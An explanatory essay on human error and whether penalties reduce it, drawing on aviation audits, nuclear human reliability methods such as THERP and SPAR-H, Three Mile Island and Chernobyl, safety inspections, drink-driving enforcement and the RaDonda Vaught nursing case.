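On one flight, the first officer read out a checklist item about the air supply from the auxiliary power unit. The captain looked at the switch and answered "On", but it was off. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing". A pilot expects to find a switch in the right position because he has just set it, and because it has been right on almost every earlier flight. In a quick glance, he sees what he expects. He may also remember setting the switch on a previous flight, perhaps only hours earlier, and mistake this for a memory of the current flight.

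Pilots run the same checklists so often that they can say "set" before their eyes reach the control. Reading each item slowly takes effort, and the crew is often in a hurry. Because the control is nearly always in the right position, pilots who stop looking properly see no sign of a problem, and their habits can get worse without their noticing.

People handle several tasks by switching between them, so a pilot who is busy with one can lose track of another. When flying the aircraft becomes difficult, pilots tend to drop monitoring first, even though they need it most then.

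The same error can be harmless on one flight and fatal on another. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a flight on which the first officer forgot to put the cabin pressurisation system into flight mode. Both pilots then missed the wrong setting during two checklists that included it. This was one of the 60 flights, none of which ended in an accident.

In August 2005, the pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 leaving Cyprus did not notice that the pressurisation system was on manual, where maintenance staff had apparently left it. They missed the setting in their preflight checks and on two checklists. As the aircraft climbed, a horn warned them about the cabin pressure, but they apparently mistook it for the warning that the controls are wrongly set for take-off, which uses the same horn. They kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. The aircraft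 flew on autopilot until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died.

### Audits without punishment

Airlines have collected much larger samples through line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights. The method grew out of a project that Delta Air Lines and the University of Texas began in 1994. Klinect, Murray and colleagues explain in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* how it protects pilots. A crew can refuse to take part, and observers do not record names, dates or flight numbers. The airline and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the results to discipline a pilot. After more than 2,200 flights, the organisers knew of no pilot disciplined because of an audit.

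The organisers wanted these protections because they expected pilots who feared punishment to put on what they called an "angel performance". They therefore assumed that the threat of punishment changes what pilots do, at least while someone is watching.

*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarises audits of 4,532 flights at 25 airlines between 2002 and 2006. Observers recorded at least one error on about 80% of flights and an average of about three per flight. Crews missed or did not respond to about 45% of the errors. A quarter of all errors led to another error or put the aircraft in an unsafe condition, such as the wrong speed or altitude. NASA's average of 15 errors per flight is much higher, probably because Berman tried to record even the most trivial deviations.

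In an earlier set of audits that Dismukes and Berman cite, 54% of the errors were intentional departures from procedure, or violations. Fear of death evidently does not stop pilots from knowingly breaking safety rules.

Becker's formula suggests that pilots still make errors because the penalty, though enormous, is very unlikely to follow any one violation. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, puts the rate of fatal accidents between 2021 and 2025 at one for every 5.6 million flights. If crews still make three errors per flight, they make about 17 million for each fatal accident. A pilot who skips a check almost always saves a few seconds without being harmed.

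One common violation is continuing an unstable approach. Airlines require an aircraft to be "stabilised" (on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land) by a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. If it is not, the crew must go around, climbing away to try again. In the audits, 5% of flights had an unstable approach, and crews abandoned only 5% of those. On Berman's flights, nine approaches were still unstable at the required height, and eight crews landed anyway. All eight stabilised the aircraft before touchdown, one at only 200 feet above the ground.

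This evidence does not show how many errors the danger prevents, because every crew faced the same danger. Fear of crashing may be one reason that pilots get more than 99% of their actions right. The closest comparison is with crews in flight simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. In one simulator study, crews detected and dealt with 63% of their errors, compared with 36% in the earlier audits. This difference does not establish that danger makes pilots less alert, because a simulator leaves out many of the pressures of a real flight and the researchers may have counted errors differently.

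### A landing at Little Rock

*Pressing the Approach*, a 2006 Flight Safety Foundation article by Berman and Dismukes, describes a fatal decision to continue an approach. On 1 June 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420, an MD-82 jet, was heading for Little Rock, Arkansas, where the crew knew there might be thunderstorms. They saw lightning near the airport, and their radar showed a storm to the northwest. They could not yet know whether they would land before it arrived.

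As the crew approached the airport, controllers reported shifting winds, then gusts, heavy rain and poor visibility, in separate messages over several minutes. For part of that time the aircraft was facing away from the storm, so the crew could not see the storm on radar. They accepted a different runway to suit the wind. They tried a short visual approach to land sooner, then changed to an instrument approach when conditions got worse. Each change solved the latest problem but gave them more to do.

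Both pilots had been awake for more than 16 hours and would normally have been asleep at that hour. The first officer later recalled "how fast and compressed everything seemed to happen" around the last turns before landing. The pilots forgot to arm the spoilers, panels on the wings that rise on landing to press the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. They also left out the end of the landing checklist, which would have reminded them.

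Just before landing, heavy rain hid the runway. "I can't see it," the captain said, but it soon reappeared. From 200 feet down he struggled to line up in the crosswind, and an automatic system warned twice that the aircraft was descending too fast. The first officer thought about telling him to go around, but if he spoke, it was too quietly to be heard. The spoilers did not deploy after landing, so the brakes had far less effect. The aircraft ran off the side of the runway at high speed and hit the approach light supports at the far end. Eleven people died, including the captain.

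Forgetting the spoilers was a lapse, but continuing towards the storm was a mistake of judgement. Berman and Dismukes explain the mistake by plan continuation bias, the tendency to stick with a plan after circumstances have changed. They found it in at least nine of the 19 accidents they studied. A go-around always uses extra time and fuel, while a crash is very unlikely, and people tend to accept a small chance of disaster to avoid a small but certain loss. Each risky landing that ends well also makes the next one seem safer. The bias appears to get stronger towards the end of the flight.

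The growing workload helps explain the lapse. A crew that continues a difficult approach has more to do in less time, so it has less attention left to judge whether the landing will work. Acute stress narrows attention further. In 2000, a Southwest Airlines jet ran off the end of a runway in Burbank, California, after landing more than 40 knots too fast. The captain later said he had no idea how fast he was going. The workload and stress of a dangerous approach may therefore have made both crews less able to recognise the danger.

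### Would another crew have landed?

The Little Rock accident was one of 19 that Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006) examined in *The Limits of Expertise*, a conference presentation of research that became a book of the same name. The 19 were the US airline accidents between 1991 and 2000 that official investigators had blamed mainly on the crew. For each one, the researchers asked why any airline crew might have been vulnerable to the same errors in the same situation, knowing only what the accident crew knew at the time. They concluded that almost all experienced pilots would have been vulnerable.

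Their question is meant to counter hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Anyone who reads about Little Rock knows how the flight ends and sees the storm, the tiredness and the unarmed spoilers together on one page, while the crew had scattered reports and did not know how the flight would end. If they had landed safely, few people would have thought their decision remarkable.

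Some evidence suggests that it was not unusual. Dismukes and colleagues cite research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory in which crews quite commonly flew through storm cells on their way in to land. The audits also show that continuing an unstable approach was normal.

But nobody put other crews into the same approach to see what they would do, and Dismukes and colleagues accept that we can never know for certain why a crew made a particular error. "Vulnerable" is also vague, because it could mean that 90 crews in 100 would have landed at Little Rock, or only five. If only five would have, the crew that crashed showed unusually poor judgement, and better selection or training might have prevented the crash.

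The researchers also knew how each flight had ended. They looked for circumstances that would make each error understandable, but such circumstances are probably present on many flights that end safely. Because they studied only accidents, their sample excludes tired, busy crews that saw the storm, became frightened and turned away.

### How flying became safe anyway

Flying is very safe despite all these errors. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, recorded 2.2 accidents and 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures in 2025, or about one fatal accident for every nine million departures. The four fatal accidents killed 387 people. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad, which investigators have not yet explained, killed 260 of them.

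IATA, which uses different definitions, counted fewer accidents that year than ICAO (51 compared with 85) but more fatal ones (eight). Its figures show one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, so the rate has since fallen by more than a third.

Most errors do no harm because something else prevents an accident. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights they studied. In 89% of cases they could see no effect beyond a slightly weaker safeguard. About 9% put the aircraft in an unsafe condition that the crew had to correct.

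Even if neither pilot is watching as the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude, the autopilot will almost always level off correctly. If someone has entered the wrong altitude, a controller may notice. If the controller also misses the error and another aircraft is close, a collision-avoidance system will warn both crews.

Several imperfect safeguards can be very effective together. If four safeguards each miss one error in ten, and their failures are independent, only one error in 10,000 gets past all of them. But failures are often not independent. At Little Rock, tiredness and haste affected the checklist, the captain's judgement and the first officer's willingness to speak up, all within a few minutes. Dismukes and Berman think most of the accidents they studied happened this way, when several problems coincided and overwhelmed the crew.

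Some cockpit equipment makes particular errors harder to commit or easier to notice. An electronic checklist can sense the position of some switches and show which items the crew has not completed. Newer versions warn the crew if they start the next phase of the flight without finishing certain checklists. But pilots may rely on such equipment and stop checking for themselves.

Airlines also train crews to expect errors and to catch one another's. This is part of crew resource management, which teaches pilots to communicate, share work and question each other's decisions. Some captains begin a flight with a new first officer by saying that they will make errors and that the first officer's job is to point them out. This makes it easier for a junior pilot to speak up.

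Continental Airlines had observers audit its flights in 1996, then gave all its pilots a course in managing errors and made other changes. When it repeated the audit in 2000, approaches that broke the rules for a stable landing had fallen by 70%. The figure comes from one of the airline's own managers, and there was no comparison with an airline that made no changes. But it suggests that many of these violations were avoidable, and that an airline could reduce them without adding to the danger pilots already faced. Airlines also learn about errors from pilots who report their own, often under a promise of immunity.

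Airlines introduced many of these measures over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much each has contributed. The observations of crews are about twenty years old, so they cannot show whether pilots now make fewer errors or whether the safeguards stop more of them.

Airports can reduce the harm even after every other safeguard has failed. IATA reports that airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near runways probably turned some survivable accidents into fatal ones. International standards call for clear areas around runways and for equipment there that breaks away when an aircraft hits it. If a crew's error sends an aircraft off a runway built this way, everyone aboard may still survive.

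## How does the nuclear industry estimate the errors its operators will make?

Nuclear regulators also expect trained people to make errors, and they try to estimate in advance how often. To judge whether a plant is safe enough, engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and estimate how likely each one is. In many of these sequences, a pump or valve breaks and an operator also misses an alarm or turns the wrong switch. Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely the operator errors are. Its basic quantity is the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on one occasion.

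### A handbook of human error

The best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), grew out of the American nuclear weapons programme. In the 1960s Alan Swain and his colleagues collected data on human performance, mainly to make weapons assembly more reliable, and Swain later adapted the method to power plants. He and H. E. Guttmann described it in full in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Sandia National Laboratories, 1983). Boring reports in *The Diamond Anniversary of THERP* that researchers still benchmark newer methods against it.

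An analyst using THERP divides a job into steps and looks up the probability of an error at each step in the handbook's tables. An operator has about one chance in 1,000 of getting a step in a short written procedure wrong, or of reading the wrong display among several that look alike. The analyst assumes that a control room crew with only one minute to work out what has gone wrong in an emergency will certainly fail. The assumed chance of failure falls to 10% with 20 minutes, 1% with 30 minutes and 0.1% with an hour.

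The handbook was also meant to help its users recognise equipment, plant policies and written procedures that were likely to cause errors. An engineer who finds that a crew has only 20 minutes to make a diagnosis can look for a way to give them 30.

### How stress changes the estimate

THERP takes a lot of training to use, so researchers at Idaho National Laboratory produced a simpler method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They released it in 1995 and last revised it in 2005, under the name SPAR-H. It divides all tasks into diagnosis and action, with normal error probabilities of 1% and 0.1% respectively. The analyst then rates eight conditions, which are time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty and the way the plant organises its work. The penalty for an error is not among them. Each rating has a multiplier, which the analyst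 applies to the normal error probability.

High stress doubles an operator's estimated probability of error, and no level of stress reduces it. Under extreme stress, such as when the operator's life is in danger, the estimate is five times as high as under ordinary conditions.

Suppose a crew has to diagnose a fault under extreme stress (×5), with barely enough time (×10), in a highly complex situation (×5). Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, give all three values. Together they multiply the error probability by 250, but 250 times 1% is 250%, which is impossible. When three or more conditions are worse than normal, SPAR-H therefore uses an adjusted formula, where $p$ is the normal error probability and $M$ is the combined multiplier:

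$$\frac{pM}{p(M-1)+1} = \frac{0.01 \times 250}{0.01 \times 249 + 1} \approx 0.72$$

The formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. The normal odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 250 gives 250 to 99, or 250 failures in every 349 attempts. The table shows how the estimate changes if one condition in the example improves.

| Situation | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
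| Extreme stress, barely enough time, high complexity | 72% |
| The same, with normal stress | 50% |
| The same, with normal complexity | 50% |
| The same, with normal time | 25% |
| The same, with extra time | 2.5% |

Calming the crew helps, but giving them more time helps far more. A plant can gain time by changing its equipment, for example by installing a larger tank that takes longer to run dry.

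These multipliers provide little direct evidence about penalties. "Stress" in SPAR-H includes heat, noise and radiation as well as fear, and an operator struggling with a dozen alarms may not be thinking about losing their job. The normal error probabilities are also meant to describe licensed operators, who already have a career to lose, so the 1% should already reflect any benefit from that threat. Other methods include factors more closely related to penalties. In the success likelihood index methodology, a panel of experts rates each task on six factors, including the seriousness of the consequences. Another method includes deliberate violations among its eight ways of failing, and a penalty could plausibly reduce those.

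THERP also increases the error probability when stress is too low, because a bored operator may be inattentive. Errors are therefore least likely at moderate stress, as in the Yerkes–Dodson curve, so a threat could improve performance on a quiet night shift. SPAR-H omits this effect.

### Where the multipliers come from

SPAR-H took its stress multipliers for skilled operators from THERP, which had little evidence for them, and added no evidence by copying them. Data on extreme stress were scarce, as the THERP handbook acknowledged, because such research is difficult and raises ethical problems. Experiments on large penalties face much the same obstacles.

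The methods also disagree about how much stress raises the chance of error. THERP puts the chance of a wrong diagnosis under extreme stress at 25%, while SPAR-H multiplies a base rate of 1% by five to get 5%. Boring and Blackman explain that the SPAR-H figure was meant to give operators some credit while acknowledging the risk. HEART, a British method that ranks 38 conditions by their effect on error, multiplies the error probability by only 1.3 for high emotional stress, compared with 17 for an unfamiliar situation.

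Some other SPAR-H multipliers have even less evidence to support them. When the developers found no figure in THERP, they used expert judgement. Most of the multipliers for conditions that make people perform better than normal have no direct link to data, so the developers kept them cautious.

It is also unclear whether analysts should multiply these effects at all. For *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (2023), Baweja, Coles and colleagues interviewed eight developers and researchers of such methods for the NRC. The interviewees generally said that multiplying was a historical convention, and offered no strong mathematical justification for it. Experiments on combinations such as heat and noise mostly suggest that the effects add rather than multiply, though few tested more than two conditions at once.

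Adding the increases from each condition in the example would give a combined multiplier of 1 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 18 instead of 250, and an estimated chance of failure of 18% instead of 72%.

The NRC's newer method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), adds many of the effects in this way. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, set out its general framework. It divides a task into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and working as a team, and asks how a crew could fail at each. Three conditions determine the starting probability. They are how complete and reliable the crew's information is, how complex the task is and how familiar the situation is. Seventeen others, including stress, then adjust it:

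$$\text{error probability} = \left[1-\prod_{i}(1-p_i)\right]\left[1+\sum_{j}(w_j-1)\right]\frac{1}{R}$$

Here each $p_i$ is the probability of error from one of the three main conditions, each $w_j$ is the weight of one of the other conditions, and $R$ allows for the chance that the crew notices the error and recovers. To support these numbers, the NRC collected data on human error from operating experience and research, inside and outside the nuclear industry, and organised them into 27 tables. But IDHEAS still relies on expert judgement, since a panel estimated the probabilities in the NRC's version for plants running at power. When Baweja and colleagues simulated many combinations of conditions in IDHEAS, the resulting probability was above 100% for between about 1% and nearly 50% of the combinations, depending on the type of failure.

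Several of the developers cared less about the exact number than about what people did in response to it. They took an impossible probability as a sign that somebody needed to improve the conditions.

Analysts also distrust the very low probabilities that come from multiplying several small ones together, because a crew that has misunderstood the situation may make several errors in a row. They therefore often set a minimum probability, and applying one is the last step in the NRC's guide to SPAR-H. This minimum resembles the floor in the effort model, but it is not evidence that such a floor exists, because analysts chose it as a precaution.

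### Crews in simulators

Operators rarely face a real emergency, so most of the evidence on how they would cope comes from simulators and examinations. Researchers working for the NRC counted 4,071 critical tasks in one set of the exams that American operators must keep passing, and operators failed 45 of them. That is a failure rate of 1.1% among people who knew an examiner was watching and their licence depended on the result. The rate is close to SPAR-H's normal figure for diagnosis, but this may be a coincidence, because the exams mixed many kinds of task.

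The best-known test of the methods is the International HRA Empirical Study, whose overall conclusions the NRC published. Teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform in simulated accidents, and licensed crews then went through the accidents in a research simulator at Halden, Norway. In a simple version of one accident, a leak inside a steam generator, one of 14 crews failed to find and isolate the leak in time. In a harder version, where a second fault hid some of the usual signs, seven of the 14 failed. The teams' predictions for the same action could differ by a factor of ten or more.

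Forester, Liao and colleagues ran a follow-up study with four crews at an American plant's training simulator. They had more than one team of analysts apply the same method, to separate a method's weaknesses from differences between the analysts using it. The NRC later designed IDHEAS partly to reduce those differences.

Studies of this size can show that a task is hard, but they cannot confirm that the probability of error is small. If 14 crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Testing an estimate of one in 1,000 takes thousands of attempts, and only routine training produces that many. The NRC therefore developed the SACADA database with an American plant, South Texas Project, whose instructors record how crews perform in training. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute collects similar records from Korean simulators in its HuREX programme.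 These records should eventually replace some of the expert judgement, particularly for common tasks. They will be less useful for estimating errors under extreme stress, because crews in a simulator do not fear for their lives.

One result from Halden bears more directly on penalties than any of the multipliers do. In the harder accident, a relief valve kept leaking after the crew closed it, and the crew needed to shut a second valve behind it. Seven crews had a panel that correctly showed the relief valve as open, and all seven shut the second valve within five minutes. The other seven had a panel that wrongly showed it as closed, and none did. Both groups had the same training and reasons to do well.

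### Three Mile Island

A real crew had faced almost the same problem in 1979. Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve stuck open when it should have closed, and cooling water began to escape.

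A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

They then saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. They had learned in training never to let this tank fill completely, because a full tank has no cushion of steam to protect the system from surges in pressure. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so they judged from the level in the tank that the system had too much water. They cut back the emergency pumps that were keeping the reactor cool. But the tank was filling because water was boiling elsewhere in the system and escaping through the valve at the top of the tank.

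Some of the evidence contradicted this. The pressure was falling even though the level was rising, and the pipe beyond the valve was hot. But the valve had already been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high temperatures there. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the panel did little to distinguish the important ones. A supervisor who had just arrived suspected the valve, and the crew blocked the leak about two hours and twenty minutes after it began. About half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most later research found no detectable effect on the health of people nearby.

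In Reason's terms, the operators had made a mistake rather than a slip. They followed the rule on the pressurizer, so they weren't careless about it. Crews with more to fear from breaking that rule might have cut back the pumps even sooner. The later SPAR-H method multiplies the error probability by 50 when instruments are missing or misleading, and by 5 for extreme stress.

There is also better evidence than usual that another crew would have done the same. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve stuck open on a similar reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling when they saw the water level rise. The core was unharmed because the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators might repeat the error, but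 the warning did not reach Three Mile Island.

The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident, accepted that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious one. But it put much of the blame on their training, their procedures, the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. The NRC then required plants to install indicators of the relief valves' actual positions and instruments that showed how close the cooling water was to boiling. Plants also reviewed their control room layouts, trained operators more on simulators and put a technical adviser on each shift. New emergency procedures told crews how to respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they knew the cause. A crew that follows these procedures can keep the core covered even if its diagnosis is wrong.

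It is hard to say how much each change helped. The NRC's *Section 4 Human Factors Issues* reports that researchers asked specialists how much the agency's human factors programme could reduce error rates, so the estimate rested on their judgement. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns were also rare before then.

### Prison after Chernobyl

The Soviet authorities put more emphasis on punishment after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. In 1987 a court sentenced the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years each, and gave three other men shorter terms. Staff had broken some operating rules during the test that led to the explosion, and prison may deter such violations. The shift leader and the young operator at the controls had already suffered a worse penalty than prison, as both died of radiation sickness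 within weeks of the explosion.

The operators did not know that the emergency shutdown could cause a surge in power. The tips of the control rods were made of graphite, which briefly increased the reaction in the lower part of the core as the rods went in. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983. After the accident, engineers altered the control rods in the remaining reactors of the same type, made the emergency shutdown faster and changed the fuel so that boiling water would raise the power less. These changes made it safer for later operators of those reactors to press the shutdown button, whether or not they had heard about the trial.

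## When do penalties reduce harm, and when do they increase it?

Some penalties prevent injuries and deaths. Good evidence comes from workplace safety inspections and drink-driving enforcement, where the choice of who came under closer scrutiny was sometimes random.

### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Its inspectors can fine firms for breaking safety rules and order them to fix hazards. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not inspected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for injuries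 and 8% to 51% for costs. The study found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine reported evidence that injuries stayed lower for at least five years. He estimated that one inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over that time. Only about $33,000 of this was workers' compensation, and the rest was indirect losses such as lost production, which he estimated from a survey of business executives.

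Levine described the study as a randomised trial, the most convincing type of evidence. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms had been in the random draw, so they chose the comparison firms themselves.

The same team later studied a federal programme that avoids this problem. Regulators used lotteries to select workplaces for inspection from those with injury rates two to four times the national average. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, covers 13,251 workplaces. Those drawn in the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The 3% figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never visited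 about a fifth of the workplaces drawn and, within three years, visited about a quarter of those not drawn. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection in this programme led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years.

Levine acknowledged that firms may improve not only because of the threat of a fine but also because an inspector tells them about a hazard or makes them think harder about safety. Reviewers disagree about how much the fines add. The Institute for Work & Health's *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries* describes a review of 43 studies that found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and those without penalties do not. But Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing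 occupational diseases and injuries*, judged the effect of fines uncertain and the quality of the evidence low to very low.

Some of the improvement in safety that follows a fine may have other causes. Inspectors fine firms that have broken rules, and these firms have the most room to improve. Many inspections also follow an accident, and injury rates usually fall after a sudden rise whether or not an inspector visits.

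### Drink-driving and the chance of getting caught

An experiment with police in Rajasthan, India, separated the chance of getting caught from the size of the penalty. Some police stations always put their sobriety checkpoint in the best location, while others rotated it among three. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) found that rotating checkpoints reduced nighttime accidents by 17% and nighttime deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, apparently because drivers learned where they were. The punishment for drunk driving was the same in both cases, but only the rotating checkpoints were hard to avoid.

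American evidence points the same way. In *The Deterrent Effect of Targeted and Salient Police Enforcement*, Matsuzawa (2025) found that deaths in crashes involving drink or drugs rose by 12.4% in the five years after a state banned checkpoints.

These results fit a common finding in research on crime, that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. In *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin argues more specifically that the certainty of being caught deters people, not the severity of what happens to them afterwards. In Becker's formula for deterrence, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment, so the formula alone cannot explain why certainty matters more. One possible reason is that an arrest is humiliating and disruptive, whatever sentence follows. Another is that people who expect to get away with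 an offence have little reason to think about the sentence.

Harsher penalties can still reduce repeat offences. Hansen (2014), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, studied drivers whom police in Washington State had tested for alcohol. Penalties there increase sharply at a blood alcohol level of 0.08, the legal limit, and again at 0.15. Drivers can't control their level precisely enough to land just below a threshold, so those just above it should differ from those just below it mainly in their punishment. Drivers just over 0.08 were 17% less likely than those just under it to be suspected of drunk driving again within four years. Crossing 0.15 reduced repeat offences by a further 9%.

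The second threshold is the better test of severity, because drivers on both sides of it had already broken the law. For a first offence, the state suspends a driver's licence for 90 days if the reading is below 0.15 and revokes it for a year if the reading is above. Fines and jail terms also rise by just under 10%. But losing a licence keeps some people off the road, and courts order more treatment for alcohol abuse above the threshold, so fear of punishment may explain only part of the fall.

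The evidence for fines alone is weaker. In its 2026 *Inventory of Evidence-Based, Research-Based, and Promising Policies for Reducing Impaired Driving*, prepared for Washington State's legislature, the public research institute WSIPP rated sobriety checkpoints "evidence-based" and financial penalties "null", meaning that it found no reliable effect. It also rated police patrols that look for drunk drivers "null", although its estimate for patrols was larger and very uncertain. WSIPP noted that there was little research on fines, and one study it cited linked mandatory minimum fines to fewer fatal crashes.

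### What these penalties have in common

Drink-driving is a violation because the driver chose to do it, often hours earlier, when they could have arranged a lift. A penalty can influence that choice. A fine cannot make a drunk driver brake sooner, but a fine or a checkpoint may persuade that person to take a taxi, which also prevents the slips and lapses they would have made while driving drunk.

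A firm also chooses how much to spend on safety. Suppose an inspector threatens to fine a workshop for an unguarded saw. The owner can fit a guard, and a worker whose hand slips will then keep their fingers. The worker is no less likely to slip, and could not have redesigned the saw however much they feared an injury. A penalty aimed at the firm can therefore reduce the harm from slips without reducing the number of slips.

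Inspectors and traffic police can also find the problem before anyone gets hurt. A breath test catches a drunk driver who would have got home safely, and an inspector can see that a saw has no guard. But an inspector cannot tell in advance when a nurse will pick up the wrong vial. Her employer usually finds out only if the mistake harms a patient or she tells someone.

### How a penalty can hide errors

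A penalty that depends on people reporting their own errors gives them a reason to keep quiet. In a hypothetical hospital, staff make 1,000 medication errors a year and report half of them. The hospital then starts disciplining anyone who makes an error. Staff take more care and make 900 errors, but they now report only one in five. Recorded errors fall from 500 to 180, so managers think they have prevented nearly two-thirds of errors when they have prevented a tenth. They also receive 320 fewer reports that could have revealed a confusing label or a faulty pump.

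If each fault left in place causes further errors, the hospital could become more dangerous than before. That depends on how much the staff's extra care helps, how many reports are no longer filed, and what managers would have done with them.

Penalties can also increase reporting when they punish concealment. In the late 1980s, American regulators imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large factories for keeping poor injury records. Levine told Congress that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. Better recording probably explains much of the increase. An inspector can find unreported injuries by comparing a factory's log with its medical and pay records, but there are no such records of a slip that only one nurse knows about.

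### RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, gave a patient the wrong drug. The patient, Charlene Murphey, 75, was recovering from a brain bleed and needed a scan. She was anxious about the machine, so a doctor had prescribed the sedative Versed. Vaught instead injected vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles needed for breathing. Murphey died the next day.

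Vaught was helping across several units that day and training a new nurse. She took the drug from an automated cabinet, which normally offers only the drugs prescribed for that patient. She typed "VE" for Versed, but the cabinet was searching by generic name, and Versed's is midazolam. When nothing came up, she used an override that opened a wider list of drugs, typed "VE" again and took vecuronium.

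Several safeguards could still have stopped Vaught. The vial had a warning on its cap that it contained a paralysing agent. Vecuronium is a powder that a nurse has to mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. Vaught noticed the difference but carried on. The scanning area had no barcode reader to check the drug against the prescription, and nurses could remove a paralysing drug from the cabinet without a second nurse's confirmation. After the injection, nobody stayed to monitor Murphey's breathing.

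Vaught learned of her error after Murphey's heart stopped, and she reported it at once. The hospital fired her. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation. The nurse and lecturer Linda Paradiso sees this as a betrayal of someone who did what hospitals ask of their staff. In *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022), she points out that federal investigators found serious deficiencies in the hospital's systems, and that the hospital had failed to report the death properly.

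Prosecutors argued that the case was about one nurse's conduct, not nursing in general, and that she had missed or passed over too many warnings for this to be an ordinary slip. In Reason's terms, choosing the wrong name from a list was a slip, and failing to read the label was probably another. The override looks more like a violation, but only if nurses were not supposed to use it. Vaught's defence said that nurses at her hospital routinely used overrides, partly because of problems with a new records system.

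### Did the verdict make nurses hide errors?

Many nurses said that the conviction would discourage reporting. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with eight nurses at one American hospital in the months after the verdict. The nurses thought colleagues might now conceal errors, play them down or blame someone else. Some had faced discipline, or the threat of it, over minor errors that nobody would have noticed if they had not reported them. They also described overrides as an everyday necessity.

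The interviews suggest that the verdict made some nurses more careful, though not always in ways that help patients. One said she would think harder before overriding a cabinet. Others now refused to act on a doctor's spoken instructions without a written order, even if this delayed treatment. The wait might prevent a misheard dose, but it could also harm a patient whose blood pressure is dropping.

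Eight volunteers can show what worries nurses and why, but not how common the worry is. Dekeseredy and colleagues also did not count reports before and after the verdict, so they could not tell whether anyone had stopped reporting. Finding that out would require reporting rates from many hospitals and an independent measure of errors, such as a review of patient records.

Fear of punishment was also common well before the verdict. Paradiso cites a 2021 report on a survey of nearly 192,000 staff at 320 American hospitals, conducted before the trial. More than 45% felt that their mistakes were held against them, and more than 59% worried that mistakes were kept in their personnel file. These figures had improved slightly over the previous decade. In March 2024, Kentucky became the first state to protect health workers from prosecution for unintentional errors, with exceptions for conduct such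 as wilful or malicious harm.

### Immunity for pilots who report

American aviation gives pilots an incentive to report. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

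The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Under this Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

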